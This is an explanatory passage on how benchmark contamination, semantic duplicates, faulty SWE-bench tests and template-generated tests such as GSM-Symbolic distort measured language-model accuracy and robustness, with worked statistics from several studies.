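When a tester sets aside part of a corpus as a reference set, duplicates can leave copies of it in the training data. If the tester holds out 1% of LAION-2B-en at random, about half of the held-out captions will have an identical copy in the remaining 99%. A model trained on the rest will have seen those captions even though they were held out.

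Elazar and colleagues also searched four of the corpora for 82 test sets, counting an item as contaminated if all its inputs appeared in a single document. In 15 test sets, at least 5% of the items were contaminated in at least one corpus. RedPajama contained more than half of the items for eight of these and every item of COPA, a test of cause and effect. The other 67 fell below the 5% threshold, and Elazar and colleagues describe them as absent from the corpora.

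### A larger search

Searching tens of terabytes for every phrase in a benchmark would take far too long if a program had to read the whole text each time. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoided this with an FM-index, a data structure common in bioinformatics. The method starts from a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. All occurrences of a phrase are then next to each other, so a program can count them by finding the first and the last. A complete list takes up several times as much space as the text, so an FM-index stores only a sample of it (here one entry in 32) and a compressed rearrangement of the text from which the program can recover the missing entries. The index was 44% of the size of the text, and Xu and colleagues used it to search 46 terabytes.

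To check a test item, they cut it into overlapping stretches of 50 characters, one starting at each word, and calculated

η = stretches that occur in the corpus / all stretches in the item

Xu and colleagues call an item "dirty" if η, the share of its stretches of text that occur in the corpus, is at least 80%. A question with 40 stretches is dirty if at least 32 of them occur somewhere in the corpus, even in different documents. They used a language model to separate real leaks from coincidences based on the matching documents, and it classified only 1% to 3% of the dirty items as false alarms.

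These are the percentages of dirty items for nine of the 24 benchmarks. DCLM-baseline is a filtered selection of web pages up to 2022, and the last two columns are for successive Common Crawl snapshots from early 2025.

| Benchmark | Content | The Pile (2020) | DCLM-baseline (2022) | First 2025 crawl | Second 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
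| ARC-Challenge | School science | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| OpenbookQA | Elementary science | 10.8 | 15.6 | 14.6 | 30.2 |
| SQuAD | Questions on passages | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| GSM8K | School maths problems | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| AIME-2024 | Competition maths | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| MBPP | Short Python tasks | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| SWE-bench | Software repairs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
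| HellaSwag | Common sense | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

SQuAD has the highest rate in the study, at 40.1%, but for reading-comprehension tests Xu and colleagues searched for the passage, not the question. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, which websites copy freely, so the rate doesn't show that 40% of the crowdworkers' questions had leaked. The rates for MMLU and ARC-Challenge are more worrying, because for those benchmarks they searched for the question itself. Among all dirty items in DCLM-baseline, 82.6% appeared with the correct answer in the same form as in the benchmark.

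Xu and colleagues traced examples to their sources and identified four causes of overlap between benchmarks and web text. The benchmark's makers may have taken the items from the internet, as with AIME-2024. Other benchmarks or online quizzes may reuse the items, as happened with GSM8K. Papers and blogs may quote items as examples, as with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. An item may also coincide with something already online, as with some MMLU questions. A benchmark's makers can avoid the first cause by writing new items, but they have little control over quotation and reuse after publication.

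### Measuring what contamination adds to a score

Finding an item in a corpus doesn't show that the model profited from it. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, therefore judge a definition of contamination by whether the items it flags have higher scores. They call their measure the estimated performance gain (EPG):

EPG = accuracy on the whole benchmark − accuracy on the clean items

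Suppose 200 of 1,000 items are contaminated, and a model answers 90% of those and 70% of the other 800 correctly. Its overall accuracy is 74%, so the EPG is 4 points. If c is the share of contaminated items, the definition is equivalent to

EPG = c × (accuracy on contaminated items − accuracy on clean items)

The EPG is therefore small if few items have leaked or if leaking gave the model little advantage.

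An audit's result depends on which items count as contaminated. Singh and colleagues compared four ways of matching items against a corpus, all based on runs of tokens (words or pieces of words). The most reliable one divides the length of the longest run an item shares with the corpus by the item's length. The other three add up all the shared runs, which exaggerates the contamination of items full of stock phrases, such as "is to the left of the red ball".

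Each method gives an item a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold separates contaminated from clean. For each model and benchmark, Singh and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the largest value of

z = EPG / (σ / √N)

where σ is the standard deviation of the model's results on the full benchmark and N is the number of clean items. In the example above, z is 0.04 / (0.44 / √800), or about 2.6.

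They applied this to 13 benchmarks and seven models with known training data, four from Llama 1 and three from Pythia. For the largest Llama model, the EPG was 25 points on Big Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, 18 points on HumanEval, a programming test, and at least 10 points on three other benchmarks, including MMLU. For the Pythia models, the gains were roughly 2 to 8 points. On COPA, the methods marked up to about half of the items as contaminated, but no model scored measurably higher on them. Elazar and colleagues found all of COPA in RedPajama, a reconstruction of Llama's training data, so even total overlap does not necessarily inflate a score.

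Whether an audit finds contamination can depend on its matching rule. Xu and colleagues found no contaminated HellaSwag or HumanEval items in The Pile when they required 80% of a question to match in long stretches. Singh and colleagues found substantial contamination of both benchmarks in the same corpus, but they accepted matching runs of eight tokens and, for HellaSwag, included the correct answer in the search. They suspect that some of the HellaSwag matches are harmless fragments that happen to raise the probability the model assigns to the correct answer.

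EPG also measures only a correlation. A question may appear on many websites because its subject is well known, and a model would then be more likely to answer it correctly even without having been trained on it. Choosing the threshold with the largest z-score favours large estimates. A more fundamental limitation is that EPG assumes contamination does not affect performance on the clean items.

### Semantic duplicates

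A *semantic duplicate* is a training text that is equivalent in content to a test item but worded differently. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) count a training text as equivalent if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. For example, one MBPP problem asks for a Python function that flattens a nested list. They found a function in the training corpus that does this with different code and variable names, so a search for matching strings would miss it.

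Spiesberger and colleagues looked for duplicates of test items in the published training data of the language model Olmo 3. They searched all of the data from the later stages of training and a 1% random sample of the web-scale data from the first stage, about 260 gigabytes in total. An embedding model turned each training text and test item into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar content. For each item, they took 100 texts from the most similar 0.1% of each of five training datasets. They then asked Gemini 3 Flash, another language model, whether each pair was a true duplicate, and used a stronger Gemini model to recheck the pairs it accepted.

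All of the MBPP problems had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming competitions. Spiesberger and colleagues call these lower bounds because they searched only part of the corpus and the judge missed some duplicates that human annotators recognised. However, false duplicates could inflate the figures. With 100 pairs per problem, a judge that wrongly accepted 1.4% of them would find at least one false duplicate for about three problems in four. In the hand-labelled sample, the first judge accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates. The second judge should have removed many of these errors, but the CodeForces figure remains uncertain. A more reliable result is that the single most similar text was a duplicate for 28.4% of CodeForces problems, which is too many for an error rate of 5.5% to explain.

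The usual methods of cleaning a corpus remove few of these texts. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced the filters that several developers had described and applied them to the duplicates they had found. Together, the filters removed 10.87% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.57% of the MBPP duplicates.

To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half. (Fine-tuning is further training on a small, specialised dataset.) They then tested the model on the original items of both halves and on a related benchmark. MuSR tests multi-step reasoning about short stories, and ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles. The table below gives accuracies as percentages. Where they tried several kinds of semantic duplicate, it shows the most heavily altered kind for MuSR and simple paraphrases for ZebraLogic.

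| Benchmark and related benchmark | Fine-tuning data | Duplicated half | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, TrueDetective | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, ARC-Challenge | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
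| MBPP, HumanEval | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

Accuracy on MuSR rose by more than 20 points, and it rose as much on the half without duplicates as on the half with them. Accuracy on TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles, stayed about the same. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, meaning that the model improved on the benchmark but not on related tasks. Training on the corpus texts most similar to MuSR, none of which were duplicates, had little effect.

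The evidence that the gain is "shallow" is weaker than the evidence for the gain itself. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so the puzzles may have been too hard for any improvement to show. ARC-Challenge tests science knowledge, which has little to do with logic puzzles. HumanEval is the closest of the three to the benchmark it was paired with, and the semantic duplicates raised accuracy on it by 11.7 points, more than on the unduplicated MBPP problems. The model therefore seems to have learned something about programming that transferred between benchmarks.

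The equal gains on both halves of MuSR also suggest that fine-tuning helped by giving the model practice with this kind of story and question, rather than knowledge of particular items. The fine-tuning data included worked reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, which would have helped with any item of this kind. It would be useful to compare these results with fine-tuning on new MuSR-style stories that duplicate no test item. If the gain were the same, the problem would be training on the benchmark's type of task, and removing duplicates would not solve it.

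Spiesberger and colleagues also ran an experiment with a more realistic proportion of duplicates. For MBPP, 40% of the most similar 0.1% of training texts were duplicates of the item in question, or 4 in every 10,000 training texts. To match this rate, they made four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR items and put these 500 texts into a fine-tuning set of 10,000. After ten passes through the data, Olmo 3 scored 11.4 points higher on the unduplicated MuSR items than the same model fine-tuned without the duplicates. The differences for two other small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, were 9.9 and 11.4 points.

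The Qwen results are more convincing than those for Olmo 3, because the two versions of Olmo 3 were indistinguishable on these items after five passes, and part of the later difference arose because the clean version got worse. The dose is also "natural" only in a limited sense. It comes from MBPP, whose simple tasks appear all over the web, while the search found no duplicates of MuSR. Because Spiesberger and colleagues duplicated 125 items at once, MuSR-like material made up 5% of the fine-tuning data.

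Even with these reservations, the experiment shows that the usual way of measuring contamination can miss its effect. In the MuSR row with semantic duplicates, the model scored 87.5% on the duplicated items and 87.9% on the others. EPG compares these two groups, so it would be about zero, even though contamination had raised both scores by more than 20 points. A tester who deleted the leaked items and reported the score on the rest would still overstate the model's ability.

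### How a leak changes the measured drop

Consider again the model that scores 90% on the reference set and 78% on the changed set. Suppose 40% of the reference items had leaked, and this raised its accuracy on those items from 84% to 99%. Without the leak, it would have scored 84% on the reference set:

0.4 × 99% + 0.6 × 84% = 90%

The real drop is then 6 points, and the other 6 come from the leak.

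Suppose the changed items are rewordings, and therefore semantic duplicates, of the reference items. A model that learned from the leaked originals may then answer both versions correctly. If it loses no accuracy on the leaked 40%, the whole drop comes from the remaining 60%, where accuracy must have fallen by 12 / 0.6, or 20 points. A measured drop of 12 points could therefore reflect a real drop of 6 or of 20, and the tester needs to know what leaked to tell which. Testers can avoid this problem by making new counterparts of an old benchmark. GSM1k and GSM-Symbolic are such counterparts of GSM8K.

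### A shift that the corpus already contains

A tester may also change the input in a way that isn't new to the model, for example by adding spelling mistakes to clean, edited English. The website that contributes the most text to C4 is Google's patent archive. It includes old documents that software converted from scans, leaving characteristic misspellings and missing words, and patents that software translated into English. A model trained on C4 has therefore seen some of both kinds of damaged text.

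Generated tests can also resemble a model's training data. Elazar and colleagues found that nearly 1% of the documents in The Pile were exactly 8,194 characters long and came from the DeepMind Mathematics dataset, a large collection of program-generated maths questions. If the same program generated new questions to test a model trained on The Pile, this would avoid exact leaks, but the format would be thoroughly familiar to the model. A drop in accuracy of only 2 points would then show that the model copes with a format it has practised, but would be little evidence of how it copes with an unfamiliar one.

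This also makes comparisons between models unreliable. If only one of two models has trained on such questions, it will appear more robust, although the two might do equally well on a format that is new to both. Hupkes and colleagues' category of "assumed shift" covers these cases, and researchers who study image models have similarly asked how closely the training images resemble the test images.

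### Dialects and topics that are missing from the test

If a tester collects items from a filtered corpus, the test inherits the gaps in it. A random sample of 10,000 pages from C4 would contain about seven in African American English. Suppose a model scores 90% on White-aligned English and 60% on African American English. The seven pages would lower its overall score by

0.0007 × 30 = 0.02 points

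If 5% of the model's users write in African American English, the loss in real use is 1.5 points overall and 30 points for those users. As with double negatives, enlarging the sample is inefficient, because it would take about 143,000 pages to find 100 in the dialect. Deliberately collecting texts in the dialect works better.

C4 also has geographic gaps. Dodge and colleagues estimated that 51.3% of its pages were hosted in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03%, although both have tens of millions of English speakers. Many websites are hosted abroad, so these figures understate how much Indians and Nigerians contribute, but probably not by enough to explain the difference.

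Dodge and colleagues expect models trained on such a corpus to do worse on text from and about minorities. They didn't test this. The expectation is reasonable, but a test drawn from the same corpus could not confirm or refute it, because the relevant texts are missing from the test and the training data for the same reason.

### Rarity mistaken for difficulty

Models can also do worse on an item because its words or numbers are rare in the training data. In Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, the clearest evidence comes from multiplication. The researchers counted how often each number occurs in The Pile and tested three models trained on it. They asked for the product of a number below 100 and each number from 1 to 50, after showing the model a few solved examples. They then compared the most frequent tenth of the numbers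 with the least frequent tenth:

performance gap = accuracy for the top 10% − accuracy for the bottom 10%

For GPT-J-6B, the largest of the three models, the gap was 77.6 points for multiplication when the prompt contained two solved examples. The gap was 16.8 points for addition, which the model had mostly mastered. Even the "rare" numbers occurred millions of times in the corpus.

Part of the gap may reflect differences in difficulty, since small and round numbers are both common and easy to multiply. But Razeghi and colleagues found a difference of more than 20 points between 24 and 23, which are about equally hard to multiply. They found almost no gap for converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero.

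If a model's score falls when a tester replaces the numbers in a maths problem, the new numbers may seem harder when they are only rarer in the training data. The tester might then blame the items rather than the model, as Calderon and colleagues recommend for material that is in fact harder. That would hide the failure a robustness test is meant to find, because a model that has learned to multiply shouldn't depend on how often it has seen a number. Matching the original and replacement numbers for frequency would distinguish rarity from difficulty, but this requires access to the training corpus or one much like it.

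These results come from an earlier generation of models. GPT-J-6B dates from 2021 and had to answer directly, while the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 write out intermediate steps. Working step by step might remove the effect, or rare terms might still cause errors within the steps. The 2022 figures don't show which happens, so the gap of 70 points or more can't be assumed to hold for current models.

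### SWE-bench

SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark for software repair, has several of these problems. Its items come from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each item pairs an issue, a report of a fault in one of 12 open-source Python projects, with the change a programmer made to fix it. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its own fix satisfies hidden tests from the original project.

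Programmers wrote the tests in SWE-bench to check particular repairs, not to examine language models, so a test may reject another solution that works equally well. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the benchmark's problems, with three engineers reviewing each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, published in February, of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. For example, one test imports a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair fails if the function has any other name. In 18.8%, the tests checked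 for additional functionality that was not in the description. One problem description covered a single mathematical fault, but its tests came from a repair that had fixed three.

The 138 problems were not a random sample, so the figure of 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 problems are all sound, 82 of the 500 are faulty, or 16.4%, but some of the 362 may not be sound. Models usually pass them, so their tests probably don't reject correct repairs, but a review of failures would not have found tests that accept incomplete repairs.

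OpenAI also found signs of contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the report alone. In one of them, the model's reasoning mentioned a parameter that the report doesn't require but that appears in the project's later release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. Each of the three could reproduce the original repair or exact details for some of the problems. The published examples prove that leaks occurred but don't show how many of the 500 problems are affected.

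Xu and colleagues had found only one dirty problem among the same number of SWE-bench items in each of the two 2025 crawls. The two results are compatible because they searched web pages for the text of the problems, while the repairs are in public code repositories, which many developers use for training. A low contamination rate from a web search is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark is clean, especially if its answers are published elsewhere.

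Faulty tests distort a robustness score even without contamination. If a share b of the items rejects every reasonable answer, a model fails those items in both the original and the changed version, and they add nothing to the drop:

measured drop = (1 − b) × drop on the sound items

With b at 16.4%, a real drop of 12 points would appear as 10. The measured drop is instead too large if a model passes a faulty item because it has memorized the published repair. Rewording the report may disrupt that recall, and the tester will count the resulting failure as a lack of programming skill.

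OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, as a replacement. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher, who made the final judgment, confirmed faults in 200 (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers also reviewed the flagged tasks, with five engineers per task, and found faults in 249 (34.1%). Nobody examined the other 445 tasks as closely, so the true share could be higher.

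Some tasks counted as "broken" can still be solved. The category includes tests that are too lenient, which the engineers chose as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark. Another 24.7% of the tasks have other faults. If none of those could be solved, no model could score above 75.3%, but the best model scored 80.3%. Some models must therefore be passing tasks with faulty tests or misleading descriptions, either by guessing what the tests require or by reproducing a memorized fix.

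OpenAI attributes the faults largely to the source of the tasks. Programmers discuss an issue at length before they agree on a fix, and the report, code and tests don't always match afterwards. The company now hopes for benchmarks written specifically for testing by experienced developers. Expert-written tests contain errors too, and expert review doesn't reliably catch them. Three engineers had approved each problem in SWE-bench Verified, including the 82 that the later audit found faulty.

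## Tests generated by templates, programs and controlled edits

Rule-generated tests avoid some of the faults found in SWE-bench because the program that generates each item also calculates its answer. But if the rule is wrong, every item has the same mistake.

### Building a test from a template

The tester first chooses something the model should be able to handle, such as a change of names or prices in a shopping problem, and writes a template with gaps for the parts that may vary:

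NAME buys N notebooks at P dollars each and pays with a B-dollar note. How much change does NAME get?

The tester then lists the permitted values. Here there are 100 names, N and P can be any whole number from 2 to 9, and B is 20, 50 or 100. The answer is B − N × P. The template also needs a condition, N × P < B, or the program could have someone buy 9 notebooks at 9 dollars each with a 20-dollar note and record the answer as −61. The program draws values for a first item and then changes one of them at a time:

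1. Mia buys 3 notebooks at 4 dollars each and pays with a 20-dollar note. How much change does Mia get? (20 − 12 = 8)
2. Kwame buys 3 notebooks at 4 dollars each and pays with a 20-dollar note. How much change does Kwame get? (20 − 12 = 8)
3. Mia buys 3 notebooks at 6 dollars each and pays with a 20-dollar note. How much change does Mia get? (20 − 18 = 2)

If a model gets the first item right and the second wrong, the change of name must be the cause. The third item is harder to interpret because the new price also changes the arithmetic, and 3 × 6 may be harder for the model than 3 × 4. This template can produce 14,100 different items, but they all require the same two steps.

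### Word overlap, adjustable difficulty and fluent edits

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published HANS, an early success of the method, in 2019. Its templates produced inference pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first, such as "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" and "The judge thanked the lawyer". The second doesn't follow from the first, but models that scored well on MultiNLI usually predicted that it did. MultiNLI had not exposed this reliance on shared words because most of its pairs with high word overlap are entailments.

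A year later, Ribeiro and colleagues turned the approach into a general tool, CheckList, which developers use to write templates that test separate skills, such as handling negation. Otmakhova and colleagues argue that CheckList is limited because developers have to design their own tests, which may miss weaknesses they didn't think of, and because templates produce little variety.

*On Robustness-Accuracy Characterization of Large Language Models using Synthetic Datasets* (2023) introduced SynTextBench, a framework that lets the tester set the difficulty. Its program takes words from a dictionary that rates them as positive, negative or neutral. For each new word in a positive item, it draws a neutral word with probability p and a positive one with probability 1 − p. It also repeats words in a nested order, so an item might read "clean flat flat clean". The researchers generated 20 datasets,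 with p ranging from 0 to 0.95. In the hardest, only about one new word in twenty indicates the right answer. The researchers chose not to use items written by a language model because these might favour that model and their difficulty would be hard to control.

The SynTextBench score combines a model's accuracy with how clearly its internal representations separate positive from negative items. Across nine older models, including BERT and T5, the score correlated at 0.93 to 0.96 with average performance on 14 real sentence tasks. The best of the other synthetic-text measures tested reached 0.65. The score's correlation with a combined measure of accuracy and robustness on the real tasks was 0.76, but with nine models the true value could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The synthetic items also have no grammar, so they can't test whether a model handles negation such as "not delicious".

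FLUKE makes controlled edits to real sentences. To keep the edits small, Otmakhova and colleagues discarded any that changed more characters than expected. Fluent changes such as negation affected the models more than flipped letters did. The effect of an edit also depended heavily on the task. When models had to find names in a sentence, the most revealing edit replaced names and cultural references with ones from regions that are probably rare in training data. When this changed the result, the models usually did better with the unfamiliar names. When models had to work out whom a pronoun refers to, mostly different edits caused problems.

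Scale helped only with surface changes such as misspellings, and the reasoning models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, were less robust than ordinary language models on some tasks. A developer who tested only misspellings could therefore wrongly conclude that a larger model was robust to other changes too. The ranking of individual edits is less certain, because each test had only about 100 items per task. If a model's result changes on 15 of 100 items, the 95% interval runs from about 8% to 22%.

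### GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made templates from 100 of the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, which require only the four basic arithmetic operations. They marked the names and numbers that could vary, set a range for each number, and added conditions, such as requiring a division to leave no remainder. A program checked that the original values met the conditions and produced the original answer. The researchers read ten random items from each template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

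They generated 50 items from each template, which gave them 50 versions of the same 100-question test. They then ran 25 models on all the versions and on three kinds of modified template. One kind had a clause removed, another had one or two clauses added, and the third, called GSM-NoOp, had an added clause that looks relevant but should not affect the answer. These are the average percentages for six of the models:

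| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Scores also varied across the 50 versions of the test. Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst scores were about 15 points apart. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some original problems had leaked into the training data. They also hypothesised that the models imitate solution steps from their training and can't reason logically.

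GSM-Symbolic states that performance dropped for all models, but in its own results o1-mini scored 1.5 points higher on the new versions than on the originals. The smaller models had larger drops, though researchers disputed whether these were larger than chance would produce.

### Chance, number size and the 100 originals

In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), a post on the blog track of the ICLR machine-learning conference, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov reanalysed the published scores. They began with the spread between versions. If a model has the same probability p of answering each of 100 questions, the standard deviation of its score is

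√(p(1 − p) / 100)

At Phi-3.5-mini's average of 82.1%, the formula gives an expected spread of 3.8 points. The actual spread was 3.4 points, no larger than chance would produce. The formula also explains why scores varied more on harder questions, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had taken as a sign of pattern-matching. Because p(1 − p) is largest at 50%, a model's scores will vary more as its average falls from 90% towards 50%, for that reason alone.

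The drop in average accuracy is hard to establish because there are only 100 original problems. Phi-3.5-mini's score of 88% on them has a standard error of 3.2 points, and its drop of 5.9 points is less than twice that. Generating more versions would not help, because the uncertainty comes from the small number of originals. Ivanova and colleagues tested each model separately and found that only 3 of the 25 did significantly worse on the new versions, while one did significantly better. They also tested seven models together, one from each family, and found weak evidence of a general drop. The p-value was 0.047 with the largest model from each family and 0.078 with the smallest.

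Two of those four significant differences may come from copying errors in the GSM-Symbolic results. The two forms of Gemma-7b have identical published scores on the new versions (25.6, with a standard deviation of 3.25), although the base model scored 50 on the original problems and the instruction-tuned model scored 33. The same is true of the two forms of Llama3-8b. If the researchers entered the instruction-tuned models' scores twice, neither the apparent halving of Gemma-7b's accuracy nor the apparent improvement in Llama3-8b's is real.

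In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that they and their critics have different views of reasoning. They argue that someone who truly understands a problem will solve it whatever names it uses, so an ideal reasoner should show practically no variation. They acknowledge that their results are not statistically significant under the assumptions of Ivanova and colleagues, and they leave readers to choose between the two sets of assumptions. Their reply supports the claim that models are inconsistent, which is reasonable because a model that solves a problem about Mia but not the same problem about Kwame has not fully mastered it. But it doesn't support the claim that accuracy drops, because a model could be inconsistent on every template and still have the same average accuracy on the original and new problems.

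Another possible cause of a drop is that the new problems are harder. Ivanova and colleagues examined the original paper's example template, a problem about a child with several kinds of toys. The original problem has 62 toys, including 14 bouncy balls, but the template allows only 100 to 500 toys and 85 to 200 balls. The researchers measured how often two models make mistakes when adding numbers of different sizes, then estimated the effect on this template. The larger numbers would lower Phi-3.5-mini's chance of getting all three operations right from 86.6% to 82.1%, a loss of 4.5 points. Llama3-8b-instruct would lose 0.8 points. Number size could therefore explain much of a drop, but estimates from one template can't establish that it did.

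In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open models. They also compared the numbers in all the questions and found that the generated questions contained larger numbers than the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered the increase too small to matter, because the models they checked could calculate almost perfectly with numbers of that size.

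To separate the two effects, Długosz and colleagues used a statistical model that allows some templates to be harder than others. They found a significant drop for 8 of the 20 models, not including the base version of Gemma-7b. They then added a measure of number size, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in a question. For a question with the numbers 3, 4 and 20, this is 0.48 + 0.60 + 1.30 = 2.38. Once they accounted for number size, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

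They also changed the format of the solved examples in the prompt. Phi-2's drop disappeared when they asked it to write a short program instead of calculating the answer, which suggests that it had trouble with arithmetic. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral showed a drop only with the original wording of the examples, which the researchers could explain only by patterns learned in training. Llama-3-8B often returned an empty answer when they changed the format, so some of its failures had little to do with mathematics.

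A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, particularly with only 100 original problems. The models in this study were also small (under 30 billion parameters) and no newer than those in the original paper. The reanalysis does undermine the general conclusion about reasoning, because the drop is uncertain for most models and has different causes in the others.

### Irrelevant clauses

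The statistical criticism does not overturn the GSM-NoOp result. Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse when the problem contained an irrelevant clause. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause did not generally restore their accuracy.

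*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) argues that many models' use of the extra clause was reasonable, because a person who mentions in a maths problem that five kiwis are small usually intends this to affect the answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released the GSM-NoOp items, so the replication used new ones. Claude Opus 4.6 added a clause to each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions. Accuracy on the 945 usable questions fell by about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the 945 clauses to be irrelevant. One rejected clause stated that officials had reclassified three of a basketball player's 3-point baskets as 2-pointers, which could well change his total.

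On the remaining 117 questions, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the losses was distinguishable from zero. The sample is too small to rule out a loss of 3 or 4 points, but it does rule out the 32 points that GPT-4o lost in 2024. Since the replication used the 2024 version of GPT-4o, progress in newer models can't explain the difference.

The audit may have removed the questions that expose the fault. If language models tend to misread the same clauses, GPT-5.5 may have marked some clauses as ambiguous because it misread them too. Claude Opus 4.6 also audited the clauses, but the two auditors agreed only moderately better than chance (a kappa of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). The more lenient auditor kept 36% of the questions, and the drop was indistinguishable from zero on those as well, though human auditors would provide a better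 check.

At least some of the original failures were real mistakes. One GSM-NoOp problem gives the current prices of school supplies, mentions that prices were 10% lower last year, and asks what the buyer should pay now. The answer is $291, but o1-preview subtracted 10% and answered $261.90, which no reasonable reading of the question supports. The 2024 scores therefore include both failures caused by distraction and failures caused by reasonable doubt about what the question meant, and nobody can separate the two without the original items.

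### New problems written by people

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* that changing the numbers in existing problems also covers only a tiny part of the possible problems. They paid people to write a new test, GSM1k, without help from any language model. The writers saw three GSM8K problems and had to produce new ones that needed a similar number of steps. Other workers then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem for which the two answers differed. This check and a general review reduced 2,108 problems to 1,375. The new answers tended to be slightly larger than those in GSM8K, so the researchers removed another 170 problems to match the sizes, leaving 1,205.

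They also checked that the two tests looked alike and were equally difficult. People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. A lower score on GSM1k is therefore unlikely to mean that its problems are harder.

Accuracy on GSM1k was up to 8% lower than on GSM8K. Almost every version and size of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on GSM1k, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the GSM8K problems tended to have larger drops in accuracy, which suggests that they had memorised some of those problems. But even the affected models could solve new problems. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on GSM1k and still solved more than half of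 it.

Comparing the two kinds of test helps to identify the cause of a drop from GSM8K:

| Cause | Old problems with new numbers | New problems of matched difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model memorised the answers | Lower score | Lower score |
| The model memorised the steps for particular problems | Little change | Lower score |
| The new numbers are larger | Lower score | Little change |
| The model is inconsistent but has not seen the problems | Same average, different answers | Same average |

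The last row matters for the dispute about GSM-Symbolic. If a model has never seen the original problems, the originals are equivalent to any other version of the test. Sensitivity to names and numbers will make the model's answers vary between versions, but it should not raise the model's score on the originals. A lower average on the new versions therefore points to contamination or harder items. To measure sensitivity, a tester should count how often the answer to the same template changes from right to wrong.

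Phi-2 probably had more than one of these problems. Its drop on GSM1k suggests contamination, and its larger drop of 11.6 points on GSM-Symbolic may also reflect its difficulty with larger numbers. GPT-4o's results on both tests show little sign of either problem.

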